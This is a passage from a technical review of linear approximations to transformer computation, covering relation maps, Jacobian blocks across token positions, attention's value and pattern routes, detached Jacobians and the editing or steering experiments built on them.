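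The map's faithfulness also depends on the source layer. For the sports relation, the map works from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and then faithfulness collapses. The researchers suggest that late layers erase information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. As evidence, they report that faithfulness kept improving in later layers when they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the answer came straight after the name. But removing those words also puts the source and the target at the same token position. With the words in place, the answer depends on information moving to a later token, and a late source layer may come after most of that movement.

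### Was regression a fair rival?

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives. One decodes the subject's state directly, as the logit lens does. Another adds a fixed vector, the average difference between o and s. A third applies the LRE method to the subject's initial embedding, before any layer has processed it. The fourth is a linear regression from s to o, fitted on the same eight examples. The LRE beat all of them in every category. The fixed vector's poor results show that the matrix is necessary, and the embedding's show that the early layers add information the map relies on.

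The comparison with regression is harder to interpret. A standard least-squares fit to eight pairs can only output weighted combinations of the eight training outputs. If none of the eight musicians plays the piano, it is unlikely to predict "piano". Each Jacobian, by contrast, includes derivatives along directions that matter for instruments missing from the examples. The comparison is a fair test of which method does more with eight labelled facts, but it is weak evidence about whether a good linear map exists. GPT-J correctly answers more than 200 of the questions about instruments, so the regression could have been fitted to many more examples.

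Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, fit relation maps on more data, using ridge regression on 75% of each relation's examples in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their score is the average gain in cosine similarity to the object's representation from using the map's prediction instead of the subject's own state. In the examples they list, the country of a landmark scores 0.94, and the constellation of a star and the maker of a product both score 0.92. The father relation scores 0.69 and the CEO relation 0.62.

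With eight Jacobians on GPT-J, the first three of these relations had faithfulness scores of only 0.36, 0.41 and 0.31. The two scales aren't directly comparable and the models differ, but Lu and colleagues find that their score correlates strongly with faithfulness across 28 relations (0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model). So some of the failures in 2023 may well have come from the fitting method. The CEO and father relations score badly with both methods, so they are better candidates for relations the model computes nonlinearly. But regression also exploits correlations, so a good fit doesn't establish that the model's computation is linear.

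In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the LRE with a trained linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked each model about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness, and trained the classifier to predict the model's answer probabilities from its hidden state for the sentence without the question. On tense and truthfulness, the classifier matched both models' answers with an F1 score of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The LRE came close only on truthfulness. On some of the other questions, it was biased towards a few answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" in the language task.

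Valer and colleagues conclude that the LRE misses linear relations that their classifier detects. They also found the LRE very sensitive to the choice of β and slow to compute. It took about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, while their classifier took about 40 minutes for all layers. This time, though, the trained classifier had more data than the LRE. It learned from 80% of each dataset of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and chose from at most 20 answers, while the LRE used a small set of examples and a different prompt format. The result is good evidence that a linear map exists for these properties, but it doesn't show that the LRE would do worse with equal data.

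### Editing a subject by inverting the map

A map can predict the model's answers without describing anything that the model uses. To check for this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map and used it to change the answers. Suppose we want GPT-J to predict "guitar" for Miles Davis. Let s and o be the source and target states for Davis, and let s′ and o′ be those for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. If the map holds for both musicians, then

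o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset and leaves o′ − o = βW(s′ − s). The necessary change to Davis's state is therefore

Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Larger edits worked better in practice, so the researchers multiplied this edit by β, which gives Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o). For GPT-J, the result is 2.25 times as large as the edit calculated from the map, so the map that best predicts the model's output is not quite the best one for editing. They add Δs to the subject's state and run the rest of the model as normal. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction.

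The exact inverse W⁻¹ doesn't work well, because it divides each component of o′ − o by the corresponding singular value of W. If a singular value is 0.01, any noise in that component grows a hundredfold and can overwhelm the other components. The edit instead uses a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts only the largest singular values and sets the other components to zero. For GPT-J, the best rank was between 17 and 243 out of a possible 4,096, depending on the relation. In tests, edit success rose with rank up to about 256 and then fell. Faithfulness stayed level at higher ranks, because small singular values cause no problems when multiplying by W.

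Averaged over relations, 81% of edits on GPT-J succeeded, with the layer and rank chosen to maximise this figure. As an upper bound, the researchers replaced s with the actual state s′. On the relations they plotted, the edit did about as well as this replacement at every layer. Inserting either o′ or the new answer's unembedding vector at the subject's position gave different results, so the edit doesn't seem to work by simply writing the answer into the subject's state.

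For almost every relation, edits succeed more often than the map's predictions are correct. For cities and their countries, edit success is 0.89 and faithfulness is only 0.44. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that the approximation is good enough for editing even when it misses part of the computation. I would be cautious about what the edits establish, because the model's own nonlinear layers still compute the answer after an edit. The edit only has to move s into a region where those layers produce the new object.

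 That makes edit success good evidence that W finds directions which affect the answer, and weaker evidence that the whole function is affine.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverse to find a direction for a concept such as "located in France". They fit an LRE for the relation, subtract its offset from the target states of French cities, apply the low-rank pseudoinverse, and average the results. They take the target from an earlier layer (layer 21 in Llama-2-7B) and average it over all the object's tokens to distinguish objects that start with the same token.

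They classify a new city by checking which country's direction has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. On Llama-2-7B, this was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. On GPT-J, the figures were 81% and 75%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in most of their random splits. The directions were also better for editing, with 78% success against 69% on Llama-2-7B. This editing test is easier than the one above, because Chanin and colleagues edit every layer and only require the new object to become more probable than the old one.

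They were puzzled that fitting the LRE on a single example gave 69% accuracy when the example's object differed from the target concept, but only 31% when it was the same. The formula may explain the gap. The direction is W†(o − b), where W† is the pseudoinverse, and for a single example b = o₀ − Ws₀. If the same example supplies both the map and the concept, o equals o₀ and the direction reduces to W†Ws₀, a filtered copy of one subject's state. An example with a different object adds the term W†(o − o₀), which captures the contrast between the two objects.

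### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also used LREs to look for facts that the model encodes but doesn't output. Their attribute lens applies a relation's map to a hidden state and decodes the result into a ranked list of tokens. These tokens are candidates for one attribute, such as the sport a person plays, rather than for the next token, as in the logit lens. When applied to GPT-J's hidden states for "Bill Bradley was a", one such lens shows his sport and another shows his university.

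To test the lens, the researchers prompted GPT-J to give false answers. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. Others stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. The researchers used 11,891 prompts of each type and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject.

| Prompt | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer in top three |
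|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat, model's output | 3% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63% | 78% |

So the true fact is usually still available at the subject's position when the model outputs a false one. The lens has an advantage over an ordinary probe because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives, not from a classifier trained to find the right answer. But the lens is only as good as the map for the relation, so it would be of little use for checking whether a model encodes who a company's CEO is.

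### What separates the relations that fit?

The number of possible answers explains only part of the pattern. The four relations with more than 100 answers (fathers, mothers, CEOs and headquarters) all have a faithfulness of 0.21 or less on GPT-J. But comparatives have 57 distinct answers and a faithfulness of 0.98, while the relation between a Pokémon and its evolved form has 44 answers and a faithfulness of 0.15.

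Comparatives may be easy because the answer looks like the subject. "Brighter" can begin with the same token as "bright", so a map that copies the word can get the first token right without producing the correct form. Xia and Kalita checked for this, and their maps tended to score the full form above the bare stem, so copying is probably not the main reason.

They also tested how much the LRE's success depends on the offset. On GPT-J, the matrix alone had a faithfulness of 90% across 14 relations between word forms, close to the full map's 95%. On other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%, so the offset contributes much more for facts and word meanings than for grammar. The gap for grammar was wider in other languages. On German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese plurals, Llama-7B scored 56% with the matrix alone and 68% with the full map.

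For factual relations, Merullo and colleagues found that edit success correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. They fitted LREs at eight points during the training of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The correlation with the average co-occurrence count for a relation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared on its own and 0.59 for the object.

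Edit success averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held regardless of when in training the relation reached the threshold, so the link between frequency and edit success is less likely to merely reflect the model's general improvement over time. It is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the training data, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

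Frequency also doesn't explain how models recall rare facts. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given five examples, OLMo-7B still named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues don't explain how the model recalls these facts.

### Relations or properties?

An LRE that fits a relation may not be specific to it. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that maps often worked on relations with the same type of answer. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were largely interchangeable, and relations about countries formed another such group. They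 conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as country or gender, and don't encode individual relations. The same pattern appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

The gender results are weak evidence by themselves, because the maps scored only about 0.65 on relations with two main answers. The grouping across many relations is more convincing. The grouping also makes sense because the map is built from a prompt that specifies the relation, so the fitted matrix only has to extract the relevant property from the subject's state.

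If maps share properties, it should be possible to store them compactly. The 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a tensor network, which builds all the matrices from a few small shared arrays. With fewer than a million parameters, it scored higher than maps fitted from eight Jacobians, which scored 0.41. They count a prediction as correct if it matches the true object, even if the model would have given another answer, so this score isn't comparable with the 0.59 above. The network was trained directly on the facts, so some of its success is probably memorisation. On new subjects from a larger set of 79 relations, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

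The network could produce a working map for an unseen relation only if a very similar relation was in its training set. Arithmetic was an exception, as training on relations such as "number plus 6" let the network score 0.96 on arithmetic relations that were not in its training set.

A map that reads a broad property should return an answer of the right type even for a subject the model knows nothing about. Lu and colleagues suspected that this leads models to make things up. They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked models about them. The only correct response was to decline to answer, but one model placed the fictional star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. Models invented answers more often for relations with higher linearity scores, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four main models. The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in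 one with 123 billion, the largest model in any of these studies of relation maps.

Each of these correlations is based on only 15 relations, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show causation. A relation with a few common answers may be easier both to fit with a linear map and to guess. Their controls suggest that this doesn't fully explain the correlations, but they can't fully separate the effect of linearity from that of easy guessing.

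Guessing also makes faithfulness harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues note that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood. A map that reproduces this answer is faithful to the model, even though the model may be guessing from the name rather than recalling a fact.

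## How does a linear map account for information that moves between token positions?

The maps for factual relations predict a state at the end of the prompt from a state at the subject's position, so they have to capture what information attention moves from one token to another, and how much.

### A grid of blocks

Suppose a prompt has n tokens and the model has width d. Stacking the hidden states of one layer gives a vector of nd numbers, and so does stacking those of a later layer. The Jacobian between them is an nd × nd matrix, which divides into n² blocks of size d × d. The block J(t, s) gives the effect of a small change at source position s on target position t when the states at all other source positions stay put. If several source states change slightly, their effects add up:

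Δy(t) ≈ Σ J(t, s) Δx(s), summed over s ≤ t.

The sum stops at t because no token can attend to a later one, so every block with the source after the target is zero. A prompt of 128 tokens has 16,384 blocks, of which 8,256 can be non-zero. At a width of 4,096 those blocks hold about 139 billion numbers. (The zeros depend on causal attention. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) differentiates a vision-language model's output with respect to the patches in its image encoder, and any patch can affect any text position.)

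Within a single layer, MLPs, normalisation and the residual stream's identity matrix affect only the diagonal blocks, where source and target share a position. All the off-diagonal blocks come from attention.

A relation map uses only one block of the grid, the one from the subject's last token to the final position. Computing the other blocks need not take much more compute, since one backward pass reaches every source position. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this to score how much each input token influences a prediction.

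### Two routes through an attention head

The output of a head at position i is Σ a(i, j) M x(j), where both the weights a(i, j) and the states x(j) can change. By the product rule, its derivative with respect to the state at position m is

a(i, m) M + Σ M x(j) ∂a(i, j)/∂x(m), summed over j.

The first term is the value route, in which the head copies the same share of token m as before, but the copied content has changed. The second is the pattern route, in which the head shifts its attention between tokens. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, call these the value path and the weight path, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calls them the value and score pathways.

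The softmax determines how attention shifts. Raising token m's score slightly increases its weight at a rate of a(1 − a), where a is its current weight, and takes the same total amount from the other tokens. For a token before position i, only that token's own score changes. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, show that the pattern route then simplifies to

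a(i, m) · M(x(m) − μ) · gᵀ,

where μ is the attention-weighted average of the states and g is the gradient of the token's score with respect to its state. This is a rank-one matrix. It responds to a single direction in the source, the one that raises the score, and moves the output along a single line, towards what token m contributes and away from the average. The value route can carry many directions at once.

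When m = i, the changed state also sets the head's query, so it can alter the scores of all the tokens. The size of this extra effect depends on how much the attended states differ, because moving attention between identical states doesn't change the head's output.

### A two-token example

Take a head at the second of two tokens. The second token has a value of −2 and a fixed score. The first token's state is a single number x, which gives it a value of 2x and a score of x. At x = 1 the first token gets an attention weight of p = 0.75, and the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. The slope with respect to x is

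2p + p(1 − p) × (2 − (−2)) = 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25.

The value route contributes 1.5 to the slope, because the value grows twice as fast as x and the head copies three quarters of it. The pattern route contributes 0.75, because attention to the first token rises by 0.1875 per unit of x and the two values are 4 apart. Freezing attention removes the pattern route, which leaves a slope of 1.5 instead of the full 2.25, a third too low.

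| New x | True change in output | Full slope predicts | Frozen slope predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 0 | −1.95 | −2.25 | −1.50 |
| −1 | −3.00 | −4.50 | −3.00 |

The full slope is much better for small changes. At x = −1, however, the frozen slope is exactly right, because both tokens have a value of −2 and the attention weights make no difference.

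The two routes can also cancel each other. If the second token's value were 10 instead of −2, the pattern route would contribute 0.1875 × (2 − 10) = −1.5, which offsets the value route's 1.5. A small change in x would then have almost no effect, but the frozen slope would still be 1.5.

Attribution graphs freeze attention because this makes a computation easier to take apart, and one variant of the Jacobian lens also freezes it. But freezing attention can affect the conclusions. Barbero and colleagues found that the output of an extremely deep decoder is sensitive only to the first token, but they assumed that the attention weights don't depend on the input, as Hankemeier and Schilling point out.

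Do and Thai looked for cases in trained models where the pattern route reverses the result, so that a change to a hidden state shrinks if attention is frozen but grows if attention can respond. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every direction behaves this way. They also found such directions in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B at every depth they tested.

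These directions seem to be uncommon, since a random search at the GPT-2 location found none within its budget. The comparison across models used two prompts per model and random 64-dimensional subspaces. Most of the directions in that comparison also depended on the query, which acts only when source and target share a position, so they are weaker evidence about movement between tokens. Still, people who edit hidden states choose directions for their unusually large effects, so rarity among random directions isn't much reassurance.

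### Indirect routes

With several layers of attention, information can also travel through intermediate tokens. By the chain rule, the block for two layers is

J(t, s) = Σ J₂(t, u) J₁(u, s), summed over positions u from s to t.

Consider three tokens with one-number states. In the first layer, token 1 affects token 2 with a slope of 0.5 and token 3 with a slope of 0.2. In the second layer, token 1 affects token 3 with a slope of 0.3, and token 2 affects token 3 with a slope of 0.4. Each token also carries its own state forward with a slope of 1. Token 1 then affects token 3 in three ways:

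- directly in the first layer, which contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- directly in the second layer, which contributes 1 × 0.3 = 0.3
- through token 2, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The end-to-end slope of 0.7 includes the indirect route, but direct attention alone could produce the same slope. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) writes the general case as a sum over all directed causal paths from source to target. In a 32-layer model, more than a billion such sequences of positions connect two tokens ten places apart, even before we distinguish between heads.

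For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a relation map includes any information about the instrument that reaches the last token through "plays", even if no one has identified that route. It also includes mixed routes, where the subject changes the state at "plays" and so changes how much the last token attends to that position.

### What one block or an average leaves out

Replacing "Miles Davis" with "Cat Stevens" changes the states at both tokens of the name, but a relation map takes only the last token's state as input. The map's offset includes the other positions' average contribution, which is the same for every subject. So if the first name's state affects the answer directly, the map can't capture how this effect differs between people.

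Averaging blocks over positions, as the Jacobian lens does, loses other information. If a feature raises the target's score at one distance and lowers it equally at another, the average is zero even if both effects are strong. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, averaging over distances favours responses that vary slowly from token to token.

Some blocks also matter more than others. Yan and colleagues measure the squared norm of the block for each pair of positions, which they call its Jacobian energy, and note that positions with more energy have a stronger influence on what the lens shows. The identity matrix tends to give diagonal blocks more energy. Hankemeier and Schilling show that within one attention layer, the average effect of any other position falls in proportion to 1/T for a sequence of length T, because the attention weights must sum to one. Their model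 forecasts traffic, but this part of the argument also applies to language models. A variant of the Jacobian lens avoids mixing diagonal and off-diagonal blocks by counting only target positions after the source.

If most of a prompt's tokens come from an image, a plain average over source positions mainly reflects the image tokens. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* therefore balances image tokens, text tokens and the prompt template's formatting tokens in this average, and counts only text positions as targets.

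### How much does each token matter?

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, reduce the grid to one number per source token, which they call the token's marginal influence. They take the Jacobian from input embeddings to logits, add up the norms of all the blocks for a source position, and divide by the total for the document. They compare marginal influence with marginal attention, which takes much less compute to calculate. Marginal attention is the attention a token receives from all heads and later positions, weighted by the size of the vector each head copies from it.

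The block norms for Qwen2.5-0.5B were estimated with random vectors on 85 documents. After removing the effect of position in the document, the rank correlation between influence and attention averaged 0.635. It was 0.022 when influence and attention came from different documents, so the match is specific to the text. Without the weighting by vector size, the correlation was 0.534.

The explanation relies on the value route. In a single layer with frozen attention, a head's block is a(t, s) M, so marginal attention measures exactly the block's effect along the token's own state. The heads' contributions could cancel when added together, but in four trained models their combined norm was at most 17% below what it would be if the contributions were orthogonal.

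They also argue that indirect routes contribute little. If two heads in different layers had randomly oriented matrices, the two-step effect would be about √(head width / model width) times its upper bound, or 0.18 times for a head width of 128 and a model width of 4,096. But they acknowledge that heads trained to work together aren't randomly oriented. I think the correlation of 0.635 is decent evidence that attention shows roughly which tokens matter, but it doesn't show what those tokens contribute, because a norm discards all the directions in a block.

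The same tokens also tend to be influential across models. Across 16 models from six families, each model's influence scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others. These scores were approximated with gradients of the next token's log-probability, which take less compute. Four Mamba models, which have no attention, matched the transformers' consensus on marginal attention almost as well as Qwen2.5-0.5B's influence scores did (0.42 to 0.47, compared with 0.50). Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the text and the task of predicting it. Maiorca and colleagues prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-token predictions must have similar influence scores if the effect of earlier tokens fades with distance.

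Measured by the same proxy, a token's influence falls slowly with distance. The decline follows a power law with an exponent of about one half to two thirds, so doubling the distance reduces influence by 29% to 37%. Between a fifth and a third of the total influence comes from more than 512 tokens back, and the decline is slower in larger models. The token at the target's own position accounts for a median of 22% to 48% of the summed block norms, depending on the model. A map from that position alone would leave out a lot, although summed norms overstate the combined effect of the other tokens when their contributions cancel.

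### One map for a whole region of an image

An object in an image usually covers many tokens, so it has no obvious last token to use as the source. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) fits one matrix for all of these tokens. A vision-language model receives an image and a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" The sources are the image tokens that enter the language model, and the target is the state from which it predicts the answer.

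The exact first-order approximation has a separate block for each image token. The researchers reduce these to one matrix J by assuming that the background doesn't affect the answer and that each of the object's k tokens has the same block, J/k. The change in the answer state is then J times the change in the object's average token. They average J over a small set of images.

The equal-share assumption matters more for reading an image than for editing it. De Senneville and colleagues edit an object by adding the same vector to all its tokens, so unequal shares cause no error to first order. For example, suppose an object has two tokens with slopes of 1.8 and 0.2, so J = 2. If we add 1 to both, the map correctly predicts a change of 2. If we add 1 only to the first, the map predicts a change of 1, but the true change is 1.8.

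The method was tested on Qwen3-VL-4B with photographs labelled for colour, material and other attributes. The table shows how accurately the map and a linear probe trained with ridge regression chose among four concepts. Both used 16 images per concept.

| Attribute | Linear map | Trained probe | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 72.5% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Material | 78.9% | 63.6% | 89.5% |
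| Shape | 65.5% | 51.9% | 74.2% |
| Activity | 84.9% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Object name | 78.7% | 86.8% | 82.3% |

The map also worked better for edits. Adding the map's direction for a new colour made the model answer with that colour 83.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 256 images per concept. This test used a different question from the one used to fit the map. For colours outside the four used in fitting, the success rate fell to 25.2%.

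Matching the model's free answers was harder. The offset strongly favoured some words (it made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red"), so the researchers used it only to select 200 plausible answer tokens, then used the matrix to choose among them. For attributes, the map's top answer matched the model's about 30% of the time, and the model's top answer was among the map's top five 52% to 65% of the time. Some of the misses were close, such as "vehicle" for "car".

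De Senneville and colleagues also propose a reason why the Jacobian varies so much from one image to another. Training with cross-entropy loss pushes last-layer states that lead to the same next token close together, an effect known as neural collapse. As a result, when an image gradually changes from yellow to red, the answer state stays almost constant, jumps near the boundary, and levels off again. The function tanh(10x) has a similar shape, with a slope of 10 at x = 0 but only 0.002 at x = 0.5. The Jacobian may therefore be close to zero for a typical image, and a few images near a boundary may dominate the average.

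To fix this, they use the second-to-last layer as the target. For the four attribute types, this raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 75.5% on concepts used in fitting and from 40.5% to 53.3% on other concepts. The improvement fits their explanation, but neural collapse probably doesn't fully account for it. Accuracy on the object names used in fitting was 78.7% with either layer, even though the last-layer states for those answers should collapse in the same way.

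## What does it mean to write a forward pass as an exact linear map?

A tangent map needs an offset to match the model's output at the input where we compute the map. James Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* instead uses the detached Jacobian, a matrix that reproduces the output without an offset but does not give the correct rate of change.

### Freezing part of every operation

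In many recent language models, every nonlinear operation multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. We can therefore write each such operation as A(x)·x. If we compute A(x) once and hold it fixed, the operation becomes a matrix multiplication.

| Operation | Output | Held fixed | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / rms(x), times a learned scale | 1 / rms(x) | x |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) | x |
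| SwiGLU | SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Zx | SiLU(Gx) | Zx |
| Attention head | Σ a(i, j) M x(j) | a(i, j) | x(j) |

SiLU, also known as Swish, is an activation function that multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1. Gemma 3's GELU has the same form. SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, passes one of two branches through SiLU, then multiplies the two entry by entry (the ⊙ in the table). Holding the attention weights fixed keeps the input's effect through the values but drops its effect through the attention weights.

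PyTorch has a function, detach, that makes the software treat a value as a constant when it differentiates. Golden applies it to everything in the "held fixed" column and then computes the Jacobian from the input embeddings to the final output vector. The forward pass doesn't change, so the model makes the same prediction as before. The result is one matrix J⁺(i) for each input token, and the output is

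y = Σ J⁺(i) x(i), summed over all input positions i,

where x(i) is the embedding of token i. Llama 3.2 3B has a width of 3,072, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. An eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds on one GPU.

The idea comes from image denoising. Mohan and colleagues observed in 2019 that freezing is unnecessary in networks that have no biases and whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a network's ordinary Jacobian by its input gives the output.

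J(x)x is the rate at which the output changes as we scale up the whole input. Doubling the input to a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output, so this rate equals the output. RMSNorm's output stays the same when its input doubles, so J(x)x is zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we freeze the normalisation factor, J(x)x equals the output again.

The identity fails when a model's linear layers have biases. A layer that computes Wx + b adds b regardless of the input, so multiplying the input by a matrix built from the model's weights alone can't reproduce the b term. Golden's method therefore requires models without these biases.

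### SiLU at x = 2

A single activation function is enough to show the difference between reproducing an output and predicting a change. At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881, so SiLU outputs 1.762. The detached slope is the frozen factor, 0.881. The true derivative has another term, because the factor also changes with x:

sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x)) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091.

The table compares the tangent with the detached map, both computed first at x = 2 and then at x = −2.

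| Computed at | Evaluated at | True output | Tangent | Detached map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.871 | 1.850 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.238 | −0.238 | −0.238 |
| −2 | −1.9 | −0.247 | −0.247 | −0.226 |

Increasing the input from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109, but the detached map predicts an increase of only 0.088. At −2, the true slope is −0.091 and the detached slope is +0.119, so a small increase in the input lowers the output when the detached map predicts a rise. A detached map can therefore reproduce the output exactly at an input and still predict the wrong sign for the output's response to a small change in that input.

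For larger moves, the detached map can be more accurate than the tangent. The network that only scales its input to length one is again an example, with both maps computed at (1, 0). For the input (0, 1), the tangent predicts (1, 1). The detached map correctly predicts (0, 1), because its frozen factor is 1 and it leaves every vector unchanged. It is therefore right for every input of length one but wrong for other lengths. For example, it maps (2, 0) to (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

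### What Golden found in trained models

Golden tested Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest being Qwen 3 14B, and also demonstrated the method on Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Mistral model and a distilled DeepSeek model. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings gave a vector far from the output. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, which suggests that it comes from rounding.

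He then examined the singular value decomposition of each token's matrix. The input directions (right singular vectors) tended to decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin". The output directions (left singular vectors) decoded to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first".

Golden measured how many directions matter using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value and is at least 1. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. He concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole forward computation.

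A low stable rank is limited evidence that only a few directions determine a matrix's output. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2, but 101 directions affect its output. The weaker directions can even supply most of the output if the input embedding has almost no component along the strongest one. A better test would be to keep only the top few directions and check whether the model's prediction stays the same.

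Golden also compared the words decoded from the singular vectors in these two models. For 38 of the 100 phrases, Qwen's secondary vectors included related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", they included Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase and a window. For 14 phrases, Llama's words were more abstract than Qwen's. He reads the difference as a sign of how each model represents meaning. This evidence is suggestive, but it relies on sorting lists of decoded words into categories, and the prompts are only a few words long.

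### From layer to layer

The detached Jacobian also works for intermediate layers and for the output of a single attention or MLP block. As with ordinary Jacobians, multiplying the maps for successive layers gives the map for those layers combined. Unlike an ordinary Jacobian, each layer's map also reproduces the vector that the model computed at that layer.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth. Its two strongest output directions start to approach those of the final layer at layer 11 of 28, and "only", a plausible next word, first appears in the top direction at layer 19. The stable rank of the maps for individual layers instead has a large peak near the end of the network.

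In Qwen 3 14B, intelligible words appear by about layer 25. At first they are mostly general words such as "bridge" and "exit". Later layers add "coast", "span" and "deck", and by layer 33 the model's prediction, "only", is first in the list for the first token. Words from earlier layers are unintelligible, which may be because Golden decodes the output directions with the final unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does, while early layers use different coordinates.

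### Steering with a matrix

Golden also used the matrices to steer text towards a concept. He computed the detached Jacobian of an intermediate layer on the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's own hidden states:

new state = λ · (original state) + (1 − λ) · J⁺(steering phrase) · (new embeddings).

Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B generated text that put a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden describes three such examples, one per model, as pilot results and takes them as validation that the matrix captures real semantic representations.

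The steering results don't validate the exactness, however, because the matrix is exact for "The Golden Gate" but steering applies it to a different prompt, where nothing guarantees its accuracy. The low stable ranks suggest a simpler explanation for the steering. If one singular value dominates, the matrix turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output direction, so multiplying by it has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed steering vector with a strength that depends on the new prompt. Comparing the method with an ordinary steering vector for the same concept would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

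### The whole model as one tensor

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, apply the same principle to models with biases. They collect the frozen maps for all pairs of positions in a single tensor (an array with four indices), laid out like the grid of Jacobian blocks. Each layer's tensor is a product of its parts. For the usual layout, with normalisation before each component, it is

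T = (I + P N₂)(I + H N₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the two normalisation steps, H is the attention heads, P is the MLP, and the identity I is the residual stream. Multiplying these tensors across layers gives the whole model.

For an activation function φ, they hold the ratio φ(z)/z fixed, which for SiLU is the sigmoid. Biases in the queries and keys need no separate treatment because they only affect the attention weights. Every other bias passes through the later layers' tensors and adds to an offset, so the full map is affine. In practice, they patch the frozen values into the model and differentiate it, which is essentially Golden's procedure.

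The first experiment tested whether the tensor identifies the tokens that matter. It reduced the tensor to one score per pair of tokens, masked the highest-scoring tokens first, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. On DeiT-Base, an image classifier, the best version of the tensor scored 0.82, while every method based on attention matrices scored below 0.6. On BERT, a text encoder, the tensor scored 0.158 and the attention-based methods scored below 0.09.

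The advantage disappeared on three models that predict the next token (Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5). In each, a suitably weighted average of attention over heads and layers did as well as the tensor or slightly better. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mostly on nearby tokens, which makes the test less informative.

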